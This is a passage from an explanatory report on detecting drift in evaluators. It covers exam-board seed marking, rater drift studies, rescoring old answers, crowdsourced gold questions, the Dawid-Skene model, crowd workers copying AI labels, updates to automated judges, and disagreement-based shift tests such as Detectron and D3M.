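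A marker can miss the tolerance by bad luck, so a board has to decide how many misses justify stepping in. Suppose that a sound marker misses on 5% of seeds and one who has drifted misses on 20%. After ten seeds, the chances of stepping in are:

| Rule | Sound marker | Drifted marker |
|---|---|---|
| Step in after one miss | 40% | 89% |
| Step in after two misses | 9% | 62% |
| Step in after three misses | 1% | 32% |

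At a 5% seeding rate, ten seeds are spread over 200 answers. A marker who has drifted may already have marked many of those answers badly, so rechecking earlier marking is important.

Seeds are anchor items, so a change in one marker's results on the same seeds is feedback drift. Comparing markers also helps to locate the fault. If only one marker out of fifty misses a seed, that marker is probably wrong, but if most of them miss it in the same way, the definitive mark may be wrong. A developer who has only the average gap between two tiers cannot tell these cases apart.

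Some boards also have two examiners mark a random sample of longer answers without seeing each other's marks. In one version, the second examiner is always a senior, whose mark counts, so the difference between the two marks is a tier gap. Another version measures disagreement between colleagues, and the student gets the higher mark unless the two differ by more than the tolerance.

### What the exam boards' records show

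Rhead and colleagues collected about 11.8 million marks on seeds from four exam boards. They subtracted the definitive mark from the marker's mark, which makes the average difference a tier gap. Their counts for physics give these results:

| Year | Marks on seeds | Disagreement rate | Tier gap, in marks per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1.33 million | 5.3% | −0.007 |
| 2014 | 1.87 million | 6.1% | −0.005 |
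| 2015 | 2.19 million | 5.3% | −0.002 |

The disagreement rate rose in 2014 and fell back in 2015, while the gap moved steadily towards zero. The samples are large enough that the rise is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't show that the markers got worse. Students answer new questions each year and the boards choose new seeds, so the 2014 questions may have been harder to mark.

A small gap on each question can still matter because it adds up over a whole paper. Suppose a marker is, on average, 0.05 marks too strict on each of 40 questions, and the random error on each question has a standard deviation of half a mark. The paper's total will be two marks too low on average, and its random error will have a standard deviation of √40 × 0.5, or about 3.2 marks. Doubling the number of questions would double the bias but increase the random error by only 41%. For the physics papers, Rhead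 and colleagues estimated an average gap of no more than 1.5 marks in either direction and a standard deviation of up to four marks.

Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira later updated *Marking consistency metrics* with data from 2017. Consistency on six-mark questions had stayed roughly the same since 2013. The chance that a student received the definitive grade, the one that the senior examiners' marks would have produced, varied widely between subjects. It was 96% for one mathematics qualification and 52% for one in English language and literature, although in every qualification at least 95% of students received either the definitive grade or one next to it. The two subjects would need different thresholds, because a level of disagreement that is normal in English would be alarming in mathematics. A chatbot that answers coding questions and gives personal advice probably needs a separate threshold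 for each task too.

Rhead and colleagues also list several weaknesses of seeds. The definitive mark may be wrong, especially when most markers agree on a different one. Examiners who helped set the marks may later be given the same seeds to mark, and others may remember feedback they got on a seed. Boards could also make their figures look better by choosing only seeds that are easy to mark. Rhead and colleagues therefore warn that judging boards by these figures could damage the monitoring that produces them.

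Seeding lets boards correct marks before students receive their results, but these records do not show how early it detects marking problems. Measuring that would require a comparison with another regular check, such as students' requests for a review.

### How much markers drift

*Trends in Classroom Observation Scores* (Casabianca, Lockwood and McCaffrey, 2015) examines raters who scored the quality of lessons. The raters' severity changed a great deal in their first days and kept changing for nearly two years. A company that hires new evaluators when it releases a new model could easily mistake a similar change in their severity for a change in the model.

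In *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, Hoskens and Wilson (2001) followed raters of an essay in California's Golden State Examination through five successive periods. The raters drifted towards the mean. When strict raters soften and generous ones become stricter, their average may stay the same while their disagreement falls, so a drop in disagreement can be a form of drift. Hoskens and Wilson also found that some raters favoured extreme scores or particular score categories, though these habits were hard to detect over short periods.

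Hoskens and Wilson also tried to correct the drift. Table leaders, who each supervised a group of raters, received feedback on the raters' severity and passed it on in their own words. The planned comparison with a group that received no feedback failed, which Hoskens and Wilson attribute to contamination among the table leaders. A leader who has learned from feedback on one group may use the same lesson with another. The trial therefore does not show whether telling raters about their drift reduces it. A company that wants to test feedback on its own annotators would need to keep the two groups' supervisors separate, as well as the annotators.

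*The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) reports that individual raters' severity and consistency were not stable in a national English examination between 2002 and 2014. Predicting a rater's behaviour in one examination from the previous one was difficult but not impossible. A developer who measures an expert's severity only once may therefore end up applying an outdated correction.

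The largest of these datasets shows much less drift. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) analyses 644,670 scores that 1,329 raters in the United States gave to short answers with known expert scores. The raters' average accuracy did not change materially over time, although individuals varied from day to day. However, the analysis measured accuracy as the absolute difference from the expert score, so it would have missed raters who went from slightly too generous to too strict by the same amount. It also fitted a straight line to each rater's accuracy over time, which could blur a rapid change in the first few days.

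The raters were also constantly supervised. Expert-scored answers made up 5% of their work, a second rater scored another 15% of answers independently, and supervisors used the results to give feedback. Raters without these checks might drift more, and users who leave a thumbs-up receive no training or supervision.

In the same dataset, differences between individual answers explained 22% of the variation in accuracy, while differences between raters explained 3%. If a developer replaced the anchor items used for monitoring with harder ones, the raters could appear to have deteriorated even if they had not changed.

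Drift in individual scores may also have little effect on the final result. *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, from Measurement Incorporated, describes an earlier study of scoring across several years in which essay raters became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more generous on others. The cumulative effect on a student's result was less than one point on scales that spanned 432 to 582 points. Measurement Incorporated is a scoring company and has an interest in this conclusion, but it is plausible because drifts in opposite directions partly cancel out.

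### Rescoring old answers

Seeding compares markers with a standard that senior examiners set for the current season. It doesn't show whether this year's markers, including the seniors, are stricter than last year's. Testing organisations that reuse questions check this by trend scoring, in which current markers rescore answers from an earlier year. The answers haven't changed, so a systematic change in their scores should come from the markers.

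The result can be badly misleading if the organisation chooses the old answers in the wrong way. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, give an extreme example. Answers can score 1 or 2, and whatever an answer scored before, today's raters give it each score half the time. The raters behave identically in all three rows below, and only the mix of old answers differs:

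| Old answers chosen | Old average | Today's average | t | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 scored 1, 50 scored 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | No drift |
| 10 scored 1, 90 scored 2 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 6.83 | Raters have become stricter |
| 80 scored 1, 20 scored 2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | −4.66 | Raters have become more generous |

The t-statistic is the average difference, here the old score minus today's, divided by its standard error. Researchers usually treat a value beyond about 2 in either direction as evidence of a real change. The last two rows would therefore both count as strong evidence of drift, in opposite directions.

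The cause is regression to the mean. An answer with the top score can only stay there or go down, so a sample with many top scores makes the new raters look strict. This can happen even with fairly reliable raters. Suppose half of all answers scored 1 and half scored 2, and any second rater, whether from the original period or today, repeats the first rater's score 80% of the time. A researcher who rescored 10 answers with a 1 and 90 with a 2 would expect the average to fall from 1.90 to 1.74. The t-statistic would be about 3.8, even though the raters' standards had not changed.

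Organisations often have good reasons to choose such a mix. For example, if few answers earned top marks, a random sample might not contain enough of them to show whether raters are applying that part of the mark scheme correctly.

### A fair comparison

Donoghue and Sgammato's solution, which they call conditional analysis, requires a second rater to have independently scored some of the answers in the earlier period. The researcher then takes only the answers that first received a particular score and compares the second rater's scores with today's scores. Regression to the mean affects both sets equally, so it no longer looks like drift.

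In the example with reliable raters, the earlier second raters gave an average of 1.8 to answers that had first scored 2. Today's raters also give them an average of 1.8, so the difference is zero however many such answers the researcher chose. If today's raters had really become stricter, they might give those answers an average of 1.65, and give answers that first scored 1 an average of 1.15 instead of 1.2. Half of all answers first scored 2 and half first scored 1, so the differences of −0.15 and −0.05 would give an overall drift of −0.10.

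The test that performed best in their simulations combines the differences in this way:

E = Σ w_k d_k / √(Σ w_k² s_k²)

Here *d_k* is the difference for answers that first scored *k*, *s_k* is its standard error and *w_k* is the share of original answers with that score. The researcher compares *E* with a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond about ±1.96 would occur by chance 5% of the time.

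Donoghue and Sgammato ran 1,000 simulations for each of 78,750 combinations of sample size, scoring behaviour and method of choosing the old answers. The ordinary t-test's false-alarm rate stayed under control only when the chosen answers had the same mix of scores as the full set. The six versions of conditional analysis averaged false-alarm rates of 1.2% to 2.2% regardless of how the answers were chosen, and detected 75% to 79% of the simulated drifts on average.

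Those detection rates depend on which drifts the simulation included. Many were large, up to a full standard deviation of answer quality, and the tests detected nearly all of the largest. With only 50 answers, moderate drifts were much easier to miss. Small samples were also poor at revealing raters who had become worse at telling good answers from bad without becoming stricter. Such a test could therefore miss an automated judge that starts giving almost every answer the same score, as the new Mistral judge did, if its average score barely changed.

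Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022) point out in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* that the same problem arises whenever one group or scoring engine marks a set of papers and another marks a sample of them. Developers usually measure a tier gap this way. Suppose that crowd workers approve 70% of a medical chatbot's answers, and that doctors approve 80% of the answers the workers approved and 30% of those they rejected. In a random sample, the doctors approve 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 65%, so the gap (the workers' approval rate minus the doctors') is +5 points. If the developer instead sends the doctors equal numbers of approved and rejected answers, the workers have approved 50% of the sample and the doctors approve 55%, so the gap is −5 points.

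A developer who knows the original proportions can weight the sample back to 70% liked and 30% disliked. This corrects the average gap, but Donoghue and colleagues warn that the usual significance tests may still be wrong. Choosing the answers at random is simpler.

### Rescoring to explain a wider gap

The same method can help a developer find out why a tier gap has grown. Suppose the gap between the crowd workers and the doctors was 5 points in March and 16 in June. The developer asks June's workers and doctors to judge a random sample of answers saved from March, without telling them when the answers were written.

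If they show a gap of 6 points on March's answers, the change in evaluators accounts for one point of the rise. The new answers account for the other ten, which appear when the same evaluators move from March's answers to June's. If the gap on March's answers is 15 points, the change in evaluators accounts for ten points and the new answers for one.

In the first case, the new answers may differ because the chatbot has changed or because people now ask it different questions. To separate these, the developer gives March's prompts to June's chatbot and has June's evaluators judge the results. Suppose that this gap is 14 points:

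| Chatbot | Prompts | Evaluators | Gap | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | March | March | 5 | |
| March | March | June | 6 | +1, feedback drift |
| June | March | June | 14 | +8, model drift |
| June | June | June | 16 | +2, data drift |

Most of the rise comes from the chatbot. If the gap in the third row had been 7, one point of the rise would come from model drift and nine from data drift. The developer might then need to improve the chatbot's answers to the new kind of question instead of undoing the update.

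This works best for single questions. In a longer conversation, what a person writes next depends on the chatbot's last reply, so March's later messages may make no sense after June's replies. It also works better with paid evaluators than with users. Someone who rates an answer to another person's question is doing a different job from the person who asked it, and may not share that person's wish to hear agreement.

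The number of points that each kind of drift explains can depend on the order of the steps. Suppose that the lower tier is an automated judge and the developer has kept the March version. If the doctors' standards haven't changed, it is possible to measure all four combinations:

| | March's answers | June's answers |
|---|---|---|
| March's judge | 5 | 7 |
| June's judge | 6 | 16 |

Most of the rise comes from the combination of the new judge and the new answers. The two judges differ by only one point on March's answers, and the gap is only 7 points when March's judge scores June's answers. A developer who compared the judges only on March's answers would wrongly blame the chatbot. The new judge may, for instance, overrate a style that the chatbot hardly used in March. This is harder to discover with human evaluators, because nobody can bring back March's workers exactly as they were.

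The sample also has to be large enough. In this example the two tiers initially disagree on 23% of answers, so the 95% margin of error on a 5-point gap is about 9 points with 100 answers and about 5 with 400. A sample of 400 would usually be enough to tell a 6-point gap from a 15-point one, but not to confirm a change of a single point. If the doctors already judge 400 of June's answers, rescoring March's answers and testing March's prompts with June's chatbot would each add 400 judgements, together tripling the doctors' work. Most developers would probably do this only after the gap had changed, and use a smaller set of anchor items for routine checks.

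Rescoring only the answers that caused the most disagreement in March would be a mistake. If the workers approved all of them and the doctors rejected all of them, the original gap was 100 points. Any change of mind would reduce that gap, so the tiers would seem to have moved closer together.

### When the senior tier has moved

A gap of 15 points on March's answers shows that the evaluators have changed, but not which tier has changed. Each tier's approval rate on the same answers does show this:

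| Evaluators of March's answers | Workers approve | Doctors approve | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| March's evaluators | 70% | 65% | 5 |
| June's evaluators, if the workers have changed | 80% | 65% | 15 |
| June's evaluators, if the doctors have changed | 70% | 55% | 15 |

The separate approval rates would also reveal a change that both tiers shared, which cancels out of the gap.

Doctors may have good reasons to become stricter. If new research in May showed that a common dose was dangerous, the doctors would be right to reject answers in June that they had accepted in March. Retraining them to match their old verdicts would make the monitoring worse. The developer should instead update the anchor items and perhaps the chatbot.

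To distinguish better knowledge from a change in strictness, the developer can ask the doctors why they rejected answers that the earlier panel approved. If most of their reasons concern the dose, medical knowledge has changed. If they cite many small faults that the earlier panel tolerated, their standards have probably drifted. The developer can also ask the doctors to judge each March answer by what was known in March, although they may find it hard to ignore what they have learned since.

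## Crowdsourced labels checked against experts

Companies that hire crowd workers know far less about them than exam boards know about their markers. The workers find small paid tasks on websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, and can stop whenever they like. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (Tseng, Stent and Maida, 2020), a guide from Bloomberg, explains that a crowd's only training is a set of written instructions and that managers can do little to supervise individuals. Quality control therefore relies mostly on statistics, which detect some kinds of drift much better than others.

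### Gold questions, repeated items and majority votes

Gold questions are the crowdsourcing equivalent of exam seeds. Managers mix these questions, whose answers are already known, into the ordinary work. In a Mechanical Turk experiment, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (*A Glimpse Far into the Future*, 2016) put three into every task of 58 questions. Each question asked whether a phrase correctly described part of a picture. A worker's rating was the share of the last 30 gold questions that the worker had answered correctly. Those 30 questions span ten tasks, so a worker who suddenly became careless would answer 580 questions before the rating reflected only the careless work.

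The gold questions were deliberately obvious. One paired the phrase "a very tall sailboat" with a picture of a woman in a white dress. Questions like this catch workers who have stopped looking, but not workers who have started to approve fluent, wrong answers from a chatbot. To catch them, a company needs gold questions in which the fluent answer is wrong.

A manager can also show workers an item they have judged before. This check doesn't require knowing the correct answer, but a changed verdict doesn't show whether the worker has improved or declined, and workers may simply remember and repeat their earlier verdict.

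Another standard control is redundancy, in which several workers judge each item and the majority decides. If each worker is right with probability p and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority of three is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three workers are each right 80% of the time, their majority vote is right 90% of the time. But if they are right only 40% of the time on some kinds of item, the vote is right 35% of the time, and adding workers makes the result worse. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that people looking for a target that appeared in only 10% of items missed it so often that larger crowds missed it more.

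### The Dawid-Skene model

A majority vote counts a careless worker's label as much as a careful one's. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method that estimates the workers' error rates and the true labels together, without an answer key. It assumes that each item has one true label and that each worker has fixed error rates, such as wrongly approving 20% of bad answers and wrongly rejecting 5% of good ones. It also assumes that, among items with the same true label, workers make their mistakes independently.

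The calculation usually starts from the majority vote and alternates between two steps. It treats the current labels as true and works out each worker's error rates, then uses those rates to work out how likely each label is to be true. Here is an invented example with ten answers from a chatbot:

| Number of answers | Worker A | Worker B | Worker C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Approve | Approve | Approve | Approve |
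| 2 | Approve | Approve | Reject | Approve |
| 1 | Approve | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 1 | Reject | Approve | Reject | Reject |
| 2 | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |

The majority approves six answers and rejects four. Taking those verdicts as true gives the first estimate of each worker's behaviour:

| | Worker A | Worker B | Worker C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers approved | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
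| Bad answers approved | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The next step reconsiders the two answers that only C rejected. If such an answer is good, A and B behaved as usual and C made a mistake that C makes a third of the time. If it is bad, A and B each made a mistake that they make a quarter of the time. Multiplying these rates by the overall shares of good and bad answers gives

- good: 0.6 × 1 × 1 × 1/3 = 0.2
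- bad: 0.4 × 1/4 × 1/4 × 1 = 0.025

The probability that the answer is good is therefore 0.2 / 0.225, or 89%. After many rounds it settles at 75%.

Now suppose that both answers are wrong, and that A and B approved them because they were fluent. C has made no mistakes, but the final estimate is that C wrongly rejects 27% of good answers. The estimate is wrong because the calculation assumes that evaluators make errors independently, and A and B share an error.

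A single expert verdict can correct this. If an expert rejects one of the two disputed answers, the developer permanently labels it bad and reruns the calculation. C now has one fewer apparent mistake, while A and B have each wrongly approved another answer. After one round, the probability that the other disputed answer is good drops to 56%, and further rounds take it towards zero. One verdict would work the same way in a larger dataset but have much less effect.

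The choice of item matters because the estimates would not have changed if the expert had confirmed one of the four answers that everyone approved. Sending experts the disputed answers corrects labels efficiently, but experts can find a mistake that the whole crowd makes only if they also check some of the unanimous verdicts.

Assuming fixed error rates can hide drift. If a worker does the same amount of work in March and June but is 95% accurate in March and 75% accurate in June, the model estimates about 85% accuracy for both months. A developer can fit the model separately for each month, but each estimate is then based on fewer labels.

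### Steady workers and declining batches

Studies of long-running crowd work seem to disagree about how much people drift. Hata and colleagues also analysed the records of three large projects, which ran on Mechanical Turk for between three and nine months. Among workers who completed at least 100 tasks, average accuracy hardly changed:

| Work | Workers | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
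|---|---|---|---|
| Describing parts of pictures | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers about pictures | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking those questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

On the question-writing project, a worker's first five tasks predicted their accuracy at the end to within 3.4 points on average. Predicting average accuracy for every worker would have been off by 6.9 points.

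Accuracy was measured against the majority verdict of other workers, so a drift that the whole crowd shared might not have shown up. Two checks make that unlikely. The researchers' own verdicts matched the majority on 98.2% of 1,000 items, and when new workers voted on 15,000 items six months later, their majority matched the original one 99.3% of the time.

Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, looked for faster changes in CIFAR-10H, for which 2,571 crowd workers each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories such as cat and airplane. The accuracy of 18 workers fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of the session. If everyone had the crowd's average accuracy of 94.9%, chance would produce only one or two falls that large, though less accurate workers fluctuate more. Other people labelled the same photographs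 accurately, so harder pictures do not explain the falls.

Nine of the 18 annotators passed the project's gold questions. One of them dropped to about 15% accuracy around the 110th photograph and then recovered, yet answered nine of the ten gold questions correctly. With ten gold questions in a session of 200 photographs, a lapse lasting 20 photographs is likely to include only one.

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest decline in agreement. Three students, all native speakers of Setswana, labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. Their overall kappa was 0.76, which is excellent by a common rule of thumb, but that figure hides a fall from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. This version of kappa assumes that students choosing among five labels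 would agree by chance 20% of the time, so raw agreement between pairs of students fell from about 94% to 68%. The steepest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64 in kappa, came between the fourth and fifth batches.

Abdulmumin and colleagues link the decline to scheduling. Kappa was 0.98 when all three students labelled a tweet within a minute of one another, and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. But the later batches were also the most spread out, as exams approached, so the effect of the delay can't be separated from that of tiredness. Two of the students also began to give the same label many times in a row. Labelling speed was a poor indicator of falling agreement, because the students sped up most between the first two batches, while agreement was still high.

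No expert labelled these tweets, so the fall in kappa shows that the students diverged, but not who was wrong. As an early warning, Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest having annotators relabel a small fixed set of training tweets before each batch, but they did not test this. The students had discussed their disagreements on the training tweets, so they might remember the agreed labels. Unfamiliar tweets with expert labels would be a better check, and would also measure the gap between students and experts. Hata and colleagues prepared 11,290 different gold questions so that workers couldn't memorise them.

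The three sets of results are compatible, partly because they average over different periods and numbers of people. The 18 workers in CIFAR-10H were only 0.7% of the crowd. If each had lost 20 points, the crowd's average would have fallen by 0.14 points. Hata and colleagues' averages also mask some individual drift, since the typical worker describing pictures changed by 3.3 points with a standard deviation of 5.6, so a few must have changed much more.

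Selection also matters, because Hata and colleagues' figures cover only people who chose to continue for at least five hours or so, and many who were bored or struggling had probably left. In their experiment, one group of 267 workers could see their ratings and had to stay above 96%, and 200 of them stopped working once they fell below that threshold. The three Setswana annotators, by contrast, labelled every batch, so the work they did while tired stayed in the data.

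The tasks also differed in how clear the right answer was. It is rarely in doubt whether a picture shows a sailboat, while most of the students' disagreements were about whether a tweet was negative or neutral. Judging whether a chatbot's reply is helpful is more like labeling the tweets, so a developer should expect more drift than Hata and colleagues found.

Experts' judgments drift too. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. If a company's doctors review answers before work one month and between patients the next, the change in timing alone could alter the gap between their labels and the crowd's.

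### Changes that workers' own records do not show

A crowd's ratings can drift even if no worker's judgment changes. For example, if experienced workers overrate a chatbot by two points and newcomers by ten, raising the newcomers' share of the work from 20% to 50% widens the gap between the crowd and perfectly accurate experts from 3.6 points to 6. Such shifts are easy to produce, because the busiest fifth of workers in Hata and colleagues' projects did about 90% of the work. Stricter gold questions can also change the pool by driving workers away. To check for turnover, a developer can recalculate the gap using only workers active in both periods.

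New guidelines have a similar effect because they change what everyone is trying to judge. Tseng and colleagues recommend giving one person responsibility for the guidelines and telling annotators about every change. If doctors start applying a new rule against needless disclaimers on the 1st of the month and the crowd starts on the 15th, the gap between them will widen for two weeks. Gold questions based on the old rule would also penalise workers who follow the new one. Storing the guideline version with each label makes these jumps easy to recognise.

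Evaluators' standards can shift without any new instructions. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine industry practitioners use a tool that turns their grades into automated checks. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also changed their criteria, and some changed earlier grades as a result. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. The study was small, and its participants could set their own criteria, so paid workers with a fixed rubric may drift less.

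In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), both domain experts and lay users revised their criteria after seeing a model's outputs, and participants became more likely to add criteria about formatting and readability. If experts begin to reward the presentation that already impresses users, the gap between expert and user ratings will narrow even though the answers have not improved.

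*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators of a chatbot became more familiar with the criteria over two rounds, but not necessarily more accurate. In one case, they valued length and apparent effort above factual accuracy.

People also tend to miss rare things, so an improvement in the chatbot can make its evaluators worse. In a hypothetical example, 20% of a chatbot's answers contain an error and workers miss a quarter of those errors, so they wrongly approve 5% of all answers. An update halves the error rate to 10%, but workers have grown used to good answers and now miss half of the errors, so they still wrongly approve 5%. If experts find every error and neither tier rejects a good answer, the gap between the two tiers' approval rates stays at five points, although both the chatbot and the workers have changed.

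### Workers who use AI

A worker who pastes questions into a chatbot can pass most gold questions without contributing any human judgement. Recent estimates of how often this happens vary widely. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, have the most direct evidence. They matched the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly. These people had used ChatGPT for 1% of their 712,930 submissions, and this share did not rise detectably over more than three years.

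Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for signs of AI use, such as pasted text, in surveys of 250 people, but did not know for certain who had used AI. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026) tested whether any of 5,200 respondents on ten platforms were software completing the study with no person involved. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, asked researchers what they had seen in their own data.

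| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions with help from ChatGPT | 1% on Prolific |
| Xu and Malkin | People suspected of writing at least one answer with AI | Under 10% on Prolific, over 80% on Mechanical Turk |
| *AI Agent Prevalence* | Respondents that were automated | 11–16% on Mechanical Turk, at most 1% elsewhere |
| Velutharambath and colleagues | Researchers who had noticed AI-written responses | 44 of 100 |

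These figures measure different things. Of the people whose histories Sehgal and colleagues examined, 68% had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, even though it affected so few submissions. Their count may also be too low, because three-quarters of the people who donated their histories also used other AI services. Still, the choice of platform evidently matters a great deal, and a company that moved its work from Prolific to Mechanical Turk might see a sharp change in its labels.

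Ordinary checks offer little protection against AI-assisted submissions. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, about half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other short answers, the form most labels take, but Prolific's AI detector screens only open-ended answers. Requesters approved 99.6% of assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 for studies known to have banned AI. However, 5% of workers were responsible for 64% of the assisted submissions, so tracking individual workers across many tasks should work better than examining single answers.

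When crowd workers copy labels from an AI model, the effect on the gap between tiers depends on who is in the upper tier. Suppose the upper tier is an AI judge, and honest workers rate answers ten points higher than it does. Labels copied from the same model show no gap. If 1% of labels are copied, the overall gap shrinks to 9.9 points, a change nobody would notice. If 80% are copied, it shrinks to two points, and the crowd appears to have become much more accurate. If the upper tier is doctors, the gap could grow or shrink, depending on whether the AI overrates answers more or less than the workers do.

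Copying also undermines the Dawid-Skene model, because everyone who consults the same chatbot makes the same mistakes. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a check that does not need true labels. The developer has a popular AI model label the items, then compares workers only on items that the AI labeled the same way. Among answers that the AI approved, two honest workers' labels should match more often when both workers are judging the same answer than when they are judging different ones. A worker who copies the AI approves all of these answers, so their labels match a colleague's equally often in both cases.

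For example, suppose 70% of the answers the AI approved are good, and honest workers judge good and bad answers correctly 90% of the time. Two honest workers would agree 82% of the time on the same answer and 55% of the time on different ones, a difference of 27 percentage points. A copier and an honest worker would agree 66% of the time in both cases.

In tests on two sets of subjective labels with five AI models, people's labels kept more of this extra agreement than AI labels did, as long as the developer used the same model as the copier. Workers who form an opinion first and then blend it with the AI's are harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues think that finding them may require checking many labels against the truth.

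### When an automated judge is updated

A crowd of labelers changes gradually as people join, tire or leave, but an update to an automated judge can change every verdict on the same day. A new prompt can do the same without any change to the underlying model.

Li tested the anchor method on one change of each kind. The first replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised scores by 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the main test, the method identified a change of judge in all 60 runs and never flagged the system being judged.

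The second change, a stricter prompt, was harder to diagnose because it lowered the judge's scores on everyday traffic, which set off the main alarm just as a worse product would have. Li's method therefore includes a waiting period. If the alarm on the anchor items goes off before the main alarm, or within a set number of items after it, the method attributes the drop to a change in the judge. With a wait of 300 items, the method was right in 110 of 120 runs. In a second test, on summaries, the stricter prompt shifted scores further, the anchor alarm went off sooner, and the method was right in all 240 runs.

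The judge has to rescore anchors often enough for the anchor alarm to go off in time. At one anchor for every 20 ordinary items, a wait of 300 items adds only 15 anchor scores. The rule also attributes the change to the judge whenever both alarms go off within the window. If a company updates its chatbot in the same week that its judge changes, a real decline in the chatbot's answers could be mistaken for a change in the judge. To check, someone would have to rescore the new answers with the old judge or with people.

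If crowd workers copy their labels from a chatbot, an update to that chatbot can change the labels they submit, even if the company keeps the same workers, guidelines and automated judge.

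## Detecting data shift from disagreement between models

Gold questions and anchor items require known answers, which engineers often don't have when they need to check a machine-learning model's predictions. If a hospital's model predicts which patients will die within 14 days, for example, the hospital must wait two weeks to check its predictions. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of failure in the predictions alone, such as disagreement between models.

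Suppose a hospital trains two models on patients under 50 to predict survival, and one relies mainly on blood pressure and the other on kidney function. If the two measures rise and fall together in young patients, the models will make nearly the same predictions. If the measures no longer do so in new patients aged 85, the models will start to disagree. Whenever they disagree about a patient, one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 30% of the new patients, their error rates must add up to at least 30%, so at least one model is wrong on 15% or more. The calculation doesn't show which model is failing, and it doesn't count patients on whom both are wrong.

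Data drift is not always harmful. A model may work as well on new patients as on old ones, but a method that only compares patients' records will still raise an alarm. The hope is that disagreement between models rises only when the change affects their predictions.

### Detectron

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) turned this idea into a test called Detectron. The test takes a classifier already in use, its labelled training data and a small batch of new, unlabelled items. It trains a copy of the classifier to predict the known labels on the training data and to contradict the original on the new items.

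Training prioritizes the familiar data by giving each of the n new items a weight of 1/(n + 1), so disagreeing with the original on the whole batch counts for less than getting one more familiar item right. Training stops if the copy's accuracy on held-out familiar data drops by more than 5%. A second copy is then trained to disagree with the original on the items where the first copy still agreed, and the process repeats for up to five copies. The disagreement rate is the share of the batch on which at least one copy disagrees with the original.

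With enough training, a flexible model can learn to disagree with almost any prediction, so this rate means little by itself. Ginsberg and colleagues therefore ran the procedure 100 times on unseen batches of familiar data, each the same size as the new batch, and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the resulting rates. If nothing has changed, about 5% of new batches will have a rate above the threshold.

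They tested Detectron on three changes known to reduce accuracy: heart patients from different hospitals, a new set of photographs for a classifier trained on the CIFAR-10 images, and tissue slides from a different hospital. They also tried several models that had been through ordinary training separately, with no incentive to disagree. The table shows how often each method detected the change:

| Data | Detectron, 10 items | Detectron, 50 items | Separately trained models, 10 items | Separately trained models, 50 items |
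|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients | 24% | 82% | 2% | 32% |
| Photographs | 37% | 83% | 23% | 74% |
| Tissue slides | 97% | 96% | 10% | 13% |

Much of Detectron's power comes from training models to disagree. Users and experts aren't trained to contradict each other, so the separately trained models are the better guide to evaluator tiers. On the tissue slides, disagreement between those models detected the shift in only 13% of batches of 50, not far above the 5% expected by chance.

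For that search, Detectron has to train new copies for every batch, which takes a lot of computation and requires the original training data. Detectron may also miss harmful changes if the original classifier belongs to a family of models too simple for the task, because the copies come from the same family.

### D3M: train, calibrate, deploy

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes a less demanding method, Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M). It draws many alternative predictions from a single model, so it needs neither retraining nor the original data once the model is in use.

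D3M first trains a classifier whose final layer gives each possible class a normal distribution of plausible scores, rather than the single score an ordinary classifier gives. The base prediction is the class with the highest probability after averaging over these distributions.

The second step is calibration. D3M takes a batch of m familiar items that it did not train on and draws K alternative sets of predictions for them. For each set it calculates

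disagreement rate = number of items on which the set differs from the base prediction / m

and keeps only the highest of the K rates, the maximum disagreement rate. Nguyen and colleagues used 5,000 sets per batch and repeated the process for 1,000 batches. The threshold is the 1 − α quantile of the 1,000 maximum rates, where α is the false-alarm rate the user will accept.

In the third step, deployment, D3M calculates the maximum disagreement rate for a new batch of the same size and raises an alarm if that rate reaches the threshold.

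Here is an invented example with batches of 20 patients and only three sets of predictions:

| Batch | Set 1 differs on | Set 2 differs on | Set 3 differs on | Maximum disagreement rate |
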